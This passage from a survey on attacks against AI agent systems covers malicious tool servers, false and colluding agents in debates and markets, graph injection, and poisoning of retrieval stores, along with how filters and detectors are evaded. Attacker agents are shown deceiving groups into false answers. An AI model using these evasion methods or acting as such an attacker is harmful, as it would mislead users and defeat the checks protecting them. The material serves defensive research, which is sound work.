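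To scan a server, mcp-scan has to launch it, so any harmful start-up code has already run by the time the result appears. An operator who uses such a scanner should run it on a machine with nothing worth stealing. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server, which Zhao and colleagues consider slow and costly. It may be too slow for a user who wants a tool now, but a catalogue could afford it. Afsar found 195 new servers a day in the official catalogue, and scanning them all at that rate would cost about $100 a day.

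None of these detection rates comes with a false-alarm rate. Zhao and colleagues scanned only malicious servers, and Dai and colleagues' comparison covers only fake descriptions, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 100% in both tests. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the official catalogue's staff would have to check about ten honest servers a day by hand.

The application's standing instructions to the model can also help, though unreliably. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a misleading tool description worked on GPT-4o every time in the researchers' own application and never in Cursor. When they copied Cursor's instructions into their application, the success rate fell to 6.7%, or one trial in 15. But the description worked on the three other models they tested in Cursor in 93% to 100% of trials.

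Isolation limits what a fake server can reach, even if nobody recognises it as fake. To limit a server's influence on other tools, an application can keep its descriptions out of the model's context while the agent works with another server. To limit what a server's code can do at launch, the application can run each server in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without access to the user's files and passwords. Wang and colleagues recommend sandboxes for unverified servers, and Zhao and colleagues recommend running servers with the fewest possible permissions, but neither group measured how much its recommendation helps.

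Separating descriptions has a drawback, because the purchasing assistant can't compare two ordering tools if it never sees both. How well a sandbox protects the computer depends on its settings. The applications that Zhao and colleagues tested accepted excessive permissions from a server's suggested configuration in every trial, including settings that gave the server access to the computer's entire disk.

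Isolation also can't keep a tool from receiving the data it needs for its job. A fake ordering tool in a perfect sandbox still receives the clinic's order and payment details, and the counterfeit Postmark server would still have received every email. Blocking the server's connections to unknown addresses probably wouldn't have helped, because the stolen copies left as ordinary email through the service it was supposed to use.

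## False agents in discussions, votes and markets

Unlike a fake tool, a false agent affects other agents only through its messages, which they may believe, count as votes or accept as offers. A Sybil agent is one of several agents that look independent but belong to one party. The term comes from a 2002 paper by John Douceur. Some researchers also use the term for a lone agent with a hidden purpose, which blurs a useful distinction between persuading other agents and outnumbering them.

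How easily Sybil agents can enter a system depends on who governs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, shared systems whose members have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs every agent can look up who owns each one, but perhaps nobody can do this in an open environment.

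### Persuading and being counted

Suppose the purchasing assistant asks five advisers to choose between refrigerators A and C, and three of them prefer A. The manufacturer of C could add two agents that vote for C, which then wins four votes to three, although no honest adviser has changed its vote. It could instead add a single agent that joins the discussion and persuades one of A's supporters to switch. C then wins three votes to two, even without the added agent's vote.

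A system can resist persuasion by false agents and still be vulnerable to their votes, or the reverse. If the advisers never read each other's messages, an added agent cannot persuade them, but ten added agents can still outvote them. If the assistant counts only the votes of advisers it has known for years but lets newcomers speak, added agents cannot outvote anyone, but a persuasive one may still decide the outcome.

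### Groups that fail to agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended once two thirds of all agents voted to stop. Agreement was valid if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

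The groups often failed with no attacker present. Over 600 such runs, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement.

| Runs without an attacker | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, told that malicious agents might exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, not told | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Most failures were timeouts, so an operator whose agents cannot agree has little reason to suspect an attack. A general warning about malicious agents may make agreement less likely.

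The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3 14B, with 25 runs for each number of Byzantine agents. This setup matches an injection-only attacker because all eight honest agents stay. Even one added agent made valid agreement collapse. However many attackers there were, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result.

That last finding is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. The attackers had instructions to prevent agreement, so they had little reason to promote a particular number. The experiment would also have recorded a valid agreement if an attacker steered the group to one honest agent's starting number. The samples are also small, and an outcome that never occurs in 25 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 13%.

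Some of the harm probably came from the increase in the number of votes needed to end the game. Eight honest agents on their own need six votes to stop. Adding three or four agents that never vote to stop raises the requirement to eight, so the game continues if even one honest agent hesitates.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, found similar fragility in a game whose result did not count the attacker's own position. Three honest agents had to meet at one point on a line within ten rounds. They succeeded in 45.8% of games without an attack and in 14.0% with one attacker trained to obstruct them. Obstructing a group evidently takes little skill, since an attacker that announced a random position each round lowered the rate to 30.4%, about half the drop the trained attacker caused.

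### Groups that adopt a false answer

Other experiments gave the attackers a false answer to promote, and many honest agents adopted it. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the ten kept arguing for the same wrong answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent the question. They used six models and 143 questions, chosen so that a model would almost never give the attackers' wrong answer on its own.

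Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

Someone who read only the discussion would miss much of the change in the agents' private answers. With three attackers, honest agents that had been exposed to the claim privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of their turns but openly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Agents that still gave the true answer in private openly rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

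An agent answering privately might report what the group had said rather than what it believed, so Huang and colleagues went back to the saved discussions and asked the agents for their own view. With three attackers, the share of false answers fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%.

Honest agents also seemed to spread the false answer. An honest agent that did not yet hold it had a 9% chance of switching to it in a given round if no other honest agent had switched, and a 66% chance if five or more had. Part of that difference may come from the questions, because more agents are likely to switch when the true answer is hard to defend.

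Adding honest agents did not help much. A single honest agent facing one attacker ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. On the same questions, honest agents in a group of ten with one attacker did so 39.3% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues kept the group at ten agents, so each extra attacker replaced an honest agent. With one attacker, an average of about 4.0 of the nine honest agents held the false answer. If the group voted, that answer would get about 5.0 votes, including the attacker's. With three attackers, about 4.2 of the seven honest agents held the false answer, which would give it about 7.2 votes. The two extra attackers would turn an even split into a clear majority almost entirely through their own votes, because the number of honest agents holding the false answer barely rises.

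Ju and colleagues tested how much an attacker can affect a group's answers through persuasion alone. Three honest agents and one attacker debated multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge, for three rounds, and only the honest agents' final answers counted. The table shows how often those answers were right with each attacker.

| Attacker | Correct answers by honest agents |
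|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Small model without special training | 61.0% |
| Strongest earlier attack | 42.8% |
| The new trained attacker | 25.4% |

The trained attacker had three things a newcomer would usually lack: records of earlier debates, a limited number of trial debates with the real system, and the honest agents' standing instructions. But rewording those instructions afterwards barely weakened the attack, which also worked about as well on four other sets of questions.

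The attacker's position in the network mattered more. In the game played on a line of agents, the attacker had no effect when it could talk to only one other agent. This agrees with Abedini and colleagues' formulas, in which an agent at the edge has much less influence than one at the centre.

Existing defences that filter messages or give some of them less weight raised the honest agents' accuracy under attack from 25.4% to between 32% and 46%. Training the honest agents on recorded attacks raised it to 68.8%, close to the level without an attack. This training also protected them against the strongest earlier attack, but the researchers did not let either attacker adapt to the training.

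### Task, model, persuasion or number

Whether a group fails to agree or agrees on something false seems to depend mainly on the task and the attacker's goal. In both of their experiments, Ju and colleagues used Qwen3.5 9B for the honest agents and included one attacker. The attacker usually succeeded, both when it aimed to prevent agreement and when it promoted a wrong answer. So although false agreement was rare in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, agents might still accept a false claim about a refrigerator.

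How much damage an attacker does depends heavily on which model the honest agents use. In tests by Huang and colleagues, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B could each already answer 85% of the questions in one set correctly. With three attackers present, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the questions it could already answer, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%.

The attacker's skill matters too. In the debates by Ju and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 25.4% depending on which attacker did the persuading, even though the task, the honest agents' model and the number of attackers stayed the same.

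The effect of adding opponents varies by model. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) measured, in log-odds, how far eleven small models moved towards an opposing view as the number of opponents rose from none to six. A shift of 1.3 moves an undecided agent from 50% to about 79% for the opponents' view, and a shift of 4.6 moves it to about 99%.

| Model | One opponent | Three opponents | Six opponents |
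|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 4.6 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1.7 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Phi4-mini | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Ministral3-3B | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

One opponent shifted Qwen3.5-4B's position nearly as far as six did, whereas Phi4-mini's position shifted little until several opponents agreed with one another. Ministral3-3B's position hardly shifted at all. Limiting the number of newcomers in a discussion would therefore protect a group of Phi4-mini agents better than a group of Qwen3.5-4B agents.

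Mixing models may help a panel resist an attacker. In every setting tested in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), a panel with an attacker lost fewer correct answers after an honest member from a different model family joined. The benefit could come from the different model, the extra honest member or both.

None of these studies varied task, model, skill and number of agents together, so the relative importance of these factors is uncertain. In a plain vote, though, the number of agents always matters, because each added agent casts a vote whether or not it convinces anyone.

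### False sellers in simulated markets

False agents in a market can succeed by appearing often among the offers a buyer considers. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One party secretly ran three, six or nine of the sellers, all of which advertised poor cars as better ones. Each buyer saw up to five randomly chosen listings with the sellers' ratings. When a false seller's rating fell too low, that party replaced it with a new identity.

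Three false sellers earned less than 5% of revenue, and nine earned 10% to 17%, depending on whether the buyer was Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. The buyers were fairly good at avoiding the false sellers, since nine sellers out of twelve would have earned 75% of revenue if buyers had chosen at random among equally priced cars.

But buyers also declined to buy more often as the number of false sellers grew. Purchase bids fell from about ten per round with three false sellers to six with nine, so honest sellers can lose a lot of business even when an attacker earns little.

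Because the experiment replaced nine honest sellers with false ones, it overstates what an attacker could do by adding nine false sellers. If each seller offers one car, a buyer's five listings include an average of 1.25 honest ones when three of the twelve sellers are honest. If the nine false sellers had joined twelve honest ones, the average would have been about 2.9. False listings displace honest ones much as false entries displace others from the top-k, except that the listings a buyer sees are chosen at random.

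*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents bought meals and building work for customers. The study tested sellers that made false claims or hid instructions in their descriptions, but it did not test several sellers controlled by one owner. The attacks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest seller. The two small models also paid more to sellers with invented awards or reviews.

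Two other findings suggest how a large number of sellers might do harm without making false claims. Buyers accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, so a seller could gain more from speed than from quality. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value customers got fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers changed only the length of the search results, so applying this finding to a market flooded with new sellers is an extrapolation. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

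*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found some evidence of Sybil identities, multiple accounts controlled by one party, among reviewers of AI agents registered under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard. The study flagged reviewers whose accounts were funded from a common source, which made up 59.2% to 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without the flagged reviews, many agents had no rating left. Common funding is strong grounds for suspicion, though unrelated users may sometimes share a source.

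### What Moltbook's numbers show

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026. Its agents post, comment, vote and collect points called karma. Wiz, a security company that examined the site, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each. A person could register agents without any rate limit, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI.

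The researchers described the site as largely "humans operating fleets of bots", but wrote that the ratio probably reflects how new such networks are, "rather than a flaw". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* interprets the same figures more critically, as a sign of heavy centralisation behind an impressive headline number.

A person can have many agents without carrying out an attack. They may openly run separate agents for email, research and shopping, or register some as a test and never use them. A Sybil attack also requires that the agents pass as independent and that somebody uses them together, for instance to vote for the same post. The ratio shows that agent owners on Moltbook could have done this, but not how many did.

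The average also doesn't show how the agents are divided among owners. If all but one of the 17,000 owners had ten agents each, the last owner would have about 1.33 million, and the average would still be 88. To detect an attack, an investigator would have to compare the votes and messages of agents that share an owner.

Even that comparison would be difficult on Moltbook, because its database was open to anyone on the internet. Until the site fixed the flaws, Wiz could take over any account and change existing posts, so a modification attacker could have done the same. One of the site's top agents had 502,223 karma points but only 18 followers. Coordinated votes, a direct change to the database or a harmless quirk of the scoring could each explain that.

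### Agents known only by their position

A newcomer on Moltbook had to attract attention, but an impostor that answers in place of an existing agent in a workflow gets it automatically. Bappy and colleagues count this kind of substitution as a Sybil attack, although it takes only one impostor, which doesn't have to persuade anyone.

In another version of their simulation, impostors took two of three parallel positions, which would be enough to control the result in a system that decides by majority. Across all versions, substitution harmed the final answers less than the three other attacks the researchers tried. Reviewing agents later in the workflow caught some of the false content, but the system recovered from at most 22% of successful substitutions.

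Bappy and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the structure of the workflow and not on the model. For substitution, the success rates for three models differed by only two percentage points. Huang and colleagues found large differences between models, but the two studies measured different things. No model, even one that can resist a bad argument, can check a credential that the system never issued. The general formula behind Bappy and colleagues' conclusion proves little, because it defines success as a missing check and so leaves out the model.

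The recorded runs also provide less direct evidence than the simulation. The researchers found the conditions for substitution in 83.9% of recordings from a system with a single coding agent, but in only 44.0% of those from a system with two kinds of agent. In the single-agent system, the weakness probably involves tools that the agent calls again after an error, rather than agents that replace one another.

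Checking credentials would stop an impostor from answering in an existing agent's place, but the manufacturer of refrigerator C could still register ten advisers, each with its own valid credential.

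## Detecting additions by how they look

Even if all ten of the manufacturer's advisers have valid credentials, the clinics might recognise them by what they contribute. A detector examines each addition and removes those that look harmful, as a spam filter does with email. This suits an open system, because the operator doesn't need to know who is behind an addition and honest strangers can still contribute.

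The argument for detection rests on three claims. A harmful addition must differ from an honest one, because it has to produce an effect that honest additions don't. A program can measure that difference, and an attacker cannot remove it without losing the effect. If the last claim is false, a filter works only until attackers learn its criteria.

### Similar neighbours in graphs

In a graph, an added node that changes its neighbour's label usually has to differ from that neighbour, while honest neighbours tend to be alike. Chen and colleagues measure how well a node u fits in with its neighbours as

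homophily(u) = sim(r_u, x_u), with r_u = Σ x_j / √(d_j · d_u)

The sum runs over all neighbours j of u, x is a node's list of features, d is its number of links, and sim is the cosine similarity. A value near 1 means that u closely resembles its neighbours taken together. In their linearised setting, they prove that as an attacker improves an added node's features step by step, the node's similarity to its target never rises. So the freedom to choose features makes injection more harmful but also easier to notice.

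A defence called edge pruning uses this by ignoring links between dissimilar nodes. In the notation for graph neural networks introduced earlier, each round becomes

h_u(k) = σ(W_k · agg{h_v(k−1) : v is u, or a neighbour of u with sim(x_u, x_v) > t})

where t is a threshold. In the earlier marketplace example, supplier U had a feature of 0.3 and a score of 0.2 until an added supplier W, with a feature of −0.8, pulled the score down to −0.05. With only one feature, the cosine similarity is 1 if two suppliers have the same sign and −1 if they don't. A threshold of 0 therefore cuts W's link, and U's score returns to 0.2. W could keep its link by taking a positive feature, but then it could not push U's score below zero. In this tiny marketplace, the attacker cannot hide without giving up the attack.

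Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a more general result. It covers an injection attack that starts as a copy of a modification attack that only adds links, and then improves the new nodes' features by following the gradient of a linearised network. The defence cuts every link whose similarity is no higher than the lowest similarity between linked nodes in the original graph. Then

attack loss(injection, with pruning) ≥ attack loss(modification, with pruning)

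A higher attack loss means less harm, so pruning reverses the order in Theorem 1. The theorem about pruning keeps the conditions of Theorem 1 and also assumes that a node's label determines its features, so all papers on the same subject have identical features. Real papers on the same subject differ, and the theorem does not cover an attacker who takes the defence into account.

Chen and colleagues also tested such an attacker. They ran five injection attacks on the Cora citation network, first unmodified and then with the added aim of keeping new nodes similar to their neighbours. The table shows the accuracy of the best defence of each type. The combined defences add other protections, such as training on simulated attacks.

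| Attack on Cora | Best pruning defence | Best combined defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 87% |
| Five ordinary injection attacks | 83–84% | 85–86% |
| The same attacks, preserving similarity | 42–57% | 75–79% |

A model that ignores links and classifies each paper by its own features scored 61.75%, and added nodes cannot affect it. Pruning did worse than this model against all five similarity-preserving attacks. The combined defences did much better on Cora, but when the attacks targeted selected nodes in a larger citation network, the best combined defence fell from 72% to 39%, while the model without links scored 52%.

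The similarity-preserving attacks did slightly less damage to an undefended network than attacks that didn't hide. The difference was small, probably because real nodes have many features. Suppose each supplier in the marketplace also has a feature for size, which does not enter the score. If U is at (0.9, 0.3) and W at (0.9, −0.8), their cosine similarity is about 0.5. Pruning at 0 now keeps the link, and W pulls U's score down exactly as before.

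### When additions must be readable

The added nodes in these attacks were lists of numbers, but anyone adding a paper to a citation network has to submit text. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested attacks in which each new node carried a text that the defender turned into numbers. The table compares the best attack using freely chosen numbers with attacks using papers written by GPT-3.5.

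| Graph | Accuracy without attack | Freely chosen numbers | Papers written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2% | 31.1% | 80.8–86.2% |
| CiteSeer | 75.9% | 21.5% | 70.8–75.5% |
| PubMed | 87.9% | 38.3% | 75.4–86.2% |

Most of the damage disappeared because few lists of numbers correspond to anything a person might write. When the researchers converted harmful lists for Cora into text and back into numbers, the new lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to the originals. The texts were also incoherent. Attacks that made the lists more like those of normal papers survived the conversion better, but their lists were less harmful to begin with.

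The attacker also has to guess how the defender turns text into numbers. One of the attacks, which worked through the choice of words, cut accuracy on Cora from 86% to about 48% when the defender also represented papers by the words they contain. When the defender used a neural encoder instead, accuracy fell only from 87% to about 78%. Readable additions can do serious harm if the attacker guesses right, so a defender gains from keeping the encoder secret or changing it.

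Lei and colleagues suggest that a defender could ask a language model to classify each paper from its own text, without looking at neighbours. On PubMed, the model's accuracy was 89.8% with or without neighbours. On Cora, its accuracy without neighbours was 67.9%, lower than the 74.8% it achieved with them under attack. *ZeroGAR* (2026) reports that misleading text lowered language models' accuracy by about a fifth, compared with 8% for graph neural networks, and that the stronger language models lost more. But those tests corrupted existing texts, which an injection-only attacker cannot do, so such an attacker cannot affect a model that reads only the target's own text.

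Better text generators may restore some of the damage that attacks lose when they have to use readable text. Lei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which left out more of the required words as the list grew longer. Current models can probably follow such lists more closely. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), the word-based attack from 2024 lowered one network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 85.9%, while a newer attack lowered it to 80.3% through texts alone and to 56.7% through texts and links together. The later attack by Ma and colleagues also did considerable damage with added texts. Having to write readable text still hinders attackers, but probably less than it did in the 2024 experiments.

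### Ranking, misses and false alarms

Most studies of document filters report how well a filter separates poisoned texts from honest ones, and the choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose a filter gives each text in the clinics' store a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Five honest texts score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35, and two poisoned texts score 0.30 and 0.40.

When every poisoned text is paired with every honest one, ranking quality (which researchers call AUROC) is the share of pairs in which the poisoned text has the higher score. Here that is true of nine of the ten pairs, so the ranking quality is 0.9. A perfect filter gets 1, and a filter that guesses gets 0.5 on average.

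The filter also needs a threshold before it can remove anything. The miss rate is the share of poisoned texts that the filter lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unpoisoned texts that it removes.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% (2 of 2) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| 0.38 | 50% (1 of 2) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| 0.25 | 0% (0 of 2) | 20% (1 of 5) |

The AUROC is 0.9 in all three rows, so a filter with a high published AUROC can still miss every poisoned text if its threshold is wrong for the store where it runs.

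Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem in a large store. A typical experiment adds 500 poisoned texts to the 2.7 million in the Natural Questions store. A filter that caught all 500 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 27,000 honest texts, so fewer than one in fifty flagged texts would be poisoned. This is one reason most filters run only after someone asks a question, and check only the few texts the system retrieved.

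### What document filters measure

The oldest kind of filter measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(word i, given the words before it))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each word. Garbled text has a high perplexity, so this filter can catch poisoned documents that a program has optimised letter by letter. It has little to go on when a language model wrote the poisoned text, because such text is fluent.

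Other filters look for texts that fit the question suspiciously well. RAGuard, a filter from 2025, combines two signals. It compares the perplexity of different parts of a text, and it checks whether the text's similarity to the question is unusual for honest material. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count words instead. A small language model first drafts an answer from each retrieved text, and the filter then computes

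density = occurrences of words related to the question or the draft answer / number of different words in the text

and removes texts above a threshold. The idea is that a poisoned text has to contain words from the question to rank high and words from the false answer to mislead the model, whereas an honest text usually covers more ground. A second version feeds the density, the perplexity and two other measurements into a small trained classifier, so that nobody has to pick a threshold for density by hand. The weakness is easy to see in the clinics' store. A good data sheet for a vaccine refrigerator is short and consists almost entirely of the words that a buyer would ask about.

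Clustering filters compare the retrieved texts with each other. If an attacker adds five texts that all make the same claim, their vectors lie close together. TrustRAG, another defence from 2025, groups the retrieved texts by their vectors and removes a group that is too tight, after checking how much wording its members share. RAGDefender also groups texts, estimates how many are poisoned and removes that many of the most similar ones. Both rely on the attacker adding several similar texts, so they can easily miss an attacker who adds only one per question.

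### Clues that the benchmarks left behind

Researchers have reported near-perfect detection for many filters. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) shows that much of this success comes from how the test data was built. The code released with Zou and colleagues' 2024 study begins every poisoned text with the exact target question, so a filter can find these texts by looking for the question, without judging their claims.

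Kumar and Sahaym removed only the question from the released texts, and the system still retrieved 93% of them. The table shows how several detectors did on the same questions from Natural Questions before and after this change. The first detector does little more than check whether a text contains the question, so it is not a serious defence.

| Detector | Missed, with question | Missed, without question | False alarms, with and without |
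|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the question | 0% | 88% | 3% and 2% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 1% and 1% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 7% and 6% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 3% and 12% |
| TrustRAG's clustering step | 0% | 7% | 15% and 15% |

RAGuard's ranking quality fell from 0.953 to 0.758 at the same time. It had outperformed the perplexity filter mainly because of a feature that an attacker does not need to keep. The clustering filters held up much better, but they rely on another regularity of the benchmark attack, which adds five similar texts per question.

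Length was another clue in a collection of medical abstracts, where the poisoned texts were so much shorter than the honest ones that a detector that only counted words made no mistakes. When the researchers removed the difference in length, the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering step rose from 0% to 83%. The miss rate of a classifier they had trained themselves rose from 0% to 98.6%, although its ranking quality was still 0.953. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false alarms, the classifier missed 32%. Its scores still contained much of the information, but the original threshold was wrong for the new texts, as in the first row of the small example above.

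The researchers also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used poisoned texts that contained the question, and five used texts with a giveaway length or repeated passages. Two used neither, and the published material on the other six was not enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold that the defence actually uses, which can hide a large loss of honest texts. On a collection of financial documents, TrustRAG's clustering step missed less than 1% of the poisoned texts but also threw out two thirds of the honest ones.

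A filter can remove the poisoned texts and leave the model with nothing to read. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the five highest-ranked texts for each of 100 questions. It removed 99% of the poisoned texts, but all five texts were poisoned for 86 of the questions, and the filter left no texts at all for 84. A false answer is worse than no answer, but an attacker who only wants to keep the hospital's report about refrigerator C from the assistant would still succeed. Edemacu and colleagues' filter reduces the problem by fetching more texts than the model will read and using the extras to replace those it removes.

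Kumar and Sahaym report several limits to their study. They wrote the poisoned texts themselves from published descriptions, except for the released texts for Natural Questions. They re-implemented seven of the defences, and also ran the original code for only two, TrustRAG and RAGDefender. The runs of the original code used 100 questions. Every other test used 40 questions and a store of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, which is far smaller than usual in this field. Their two measures, the presence of the question and the difference in length, predicted which collections would be easy but were wrong about the direction of the effect for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

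The study offers no defence of its own, which is reasonable given that an attacker who knew about its classifier and could observe the classifier's decisions got 97.7% of the poisoned texts past it. This was the only attacker in the study that adapted to a particular defence, so the other filters' results probably overstate how well they work.

### What a defence prevents and what it introduces

A filter also changes what the model reads when it makes no mistakes of the kind just counted, and the answers may get worse. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured this by recording four answers to every question: with and without poisoned texts, and in each case with and without the defence. The question, the attacker's wanted answer and the model stayed the same. This makes it possible to count both the wanted answers that a defence prevents and those that appear only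 once the defence is on:

net reduction = prevented − introduced

With one poisoned text per HotpotQA question, the undefended system's answers contained the attacker's chosen answer for 60 of 100 questions. An adapted version of TrustRAG, including its later step for resolving contradictions, prevented 20 of these successful attacks but caused 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would have suggested a one-third reduction. With five poisoned texts per question, the same defence prevented 65 successful attacks and caused one, reducing the total from 96 to 32.

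The tie at 60 is partly an artefact of counting words. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 answers that had changed. Of the 20 cases the defence appeared to prevent, 16 were real, but only six of the 20 it appeared to introduce were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the number of endorsements fell from 35 without the defence to 11 with it.

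That judge could not tell whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions without poisoned texts. Making a model vague or evasive would also reduce false answers, and these data cannot rule out that explanation. A simpler defence, which added an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, raised the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

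The same study tested detectors that use the retrieval scores of the five texts the model is about to read. One measures the gap between scores, and another measures how widely they spread. If the pattern is unusual, the system declines to answer. The study set the thresholds on clean questions so that about 1% would cause a false alarm.

| Benchmark and model | Score-gap detector, one poisoned text | Score-gap detector, five poisoned texts |
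|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 59 of 60 successful attacks stopped | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

The collapse probably occurs because a single poisoned text stands out from four honest ones, whereas five poisoned texts resemble each other and leave no honest text for comparison. An attacker can therefore defeat this kind of detector by adding more similar texts. Clustering filters have the opposite weakness, since they need several similar texts to work. Running both would cover more cases but produce more false alarms, and an attacker could still look for a number or variety of texts that evades both.

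Dahal and Xiong used 100 questions per benchmark, and groups of ten questions shared their poisoned texts, so the results are not fully independent. They also adapted the defences to a common set-up instead of reproducing them exactly. A difference of a few questions between two defences means little here, but a fall from 59 of 60 to 0 of 96 is far too large to be chance.

### The best recent results

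Some newer defences do much better against known attacks. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests one such defence against three attack methods, separately and mixed. Mixed attacks are harder to detect by clustering because texts from different methods have less in common. The table shows how often the mixed attack succeeded with Llama 3.1 8B and five poisoned texts per question.

| Benchmark | No defence | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
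|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64% | 13% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 66% | 14% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | 88% | 21% | 14% |

ShieldRAG also gave more correct answers than the other defences in all of these cases. With GPT-4o and one attack method at a time, the attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time.

Only part of this success comes from inspecting how the texts look, and more comes from checking the evidence a second time. ShieldRAG first removes texts that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question. It then drafts a separate answer from each remaining text and searches again for evidence on each draft, leaving out the texts it has already used. The model then condenses the new evidence and weighs it against what it learned in training. Removing the filter raised the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 5% to 12%. Letting the second search return the same texts raised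 it to 19%, and drafting only one answer raised it to 22%.

The model's own knowledge helped too. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of these Natural Questions correctly without any retrieved texts, slightly more than the 77% that ShieldRAG achieved under attack. Without the step that draws on this knowledge, the attack succeeded 14% of the time instead of 5%. The model would know nothing about a refrigerator released last month, so the clinics should expect weaker protection than the table suggests.

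Unlike many earlier studies, this one also included an attacker who knew the filter's thresholds. On HotpotQA, the number of poisoned texts that passed the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 per question, and the attack's success rate rose from 20% to 27%. The filter became much less effective, but the rest of the system still worked mostly as well as before. The attacker had at most ten attempts per question and adapted only to the filter, so a more determined attacker might do better.

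### Reading the messages between agents

Detectors for groups of agents apply edge pruning to conversations. *G-Safeguard* (2025) describes a system that builds a graph of what each agent writes and which agents exchange messages. A graph neural network flags agents whose messages look anomalous, and the system cuts links to stop misleading content from spreading. The neural network has to learn from labelled examples. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a detector that needs no such examples and flags agents that depart from the theme of the discussion.

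*SAIGuard* (2026) compares a newer method with six detectors, including G-Safeguard and several general tools for finding anomalies in graphs. One of these tools expects an abnormal agent to differ from its neighbours, and another models homophily directly. Both make the same assumption as the pruning defences that similarity-preserving attacks broke on Cora. It is not yet known how well message-graph detectors work against an attacker who understands them. Hiding may be harder for this attacker than it is with lists of numbers, because other agents must be able to read the messages.

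However, a false adviser may not need to hide much. In a discussion about which vaccine refrigerator to buy, a message recommending refrigerator C is on topic. Ju and colleagues tested existing defences against their trained attacker, and the defences recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

The number of additions an attacker makes affects detection, as it does retrieval. If the manufacturer runs most of the advisers, the detector will treat their messages as normal and an honest adviser's as anomalous. An honest adviser can also stand out when there is no attacker. If only one adviser has read the hospital's report that refrigerator C froze its vaccines, its messages will differ most from the rest, and a detector that cuts its links would remove the only warning the clinics need.

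A detector that reads messages also can't detect beliefs that agents don't write down. In the discussions that Huang and colleagues ran, honest agents often adopted the false answer without openly endorsing it. Cutting off the attackers at that point would stop new messages from them, but the honest agents would still hold the false answer when they voted.

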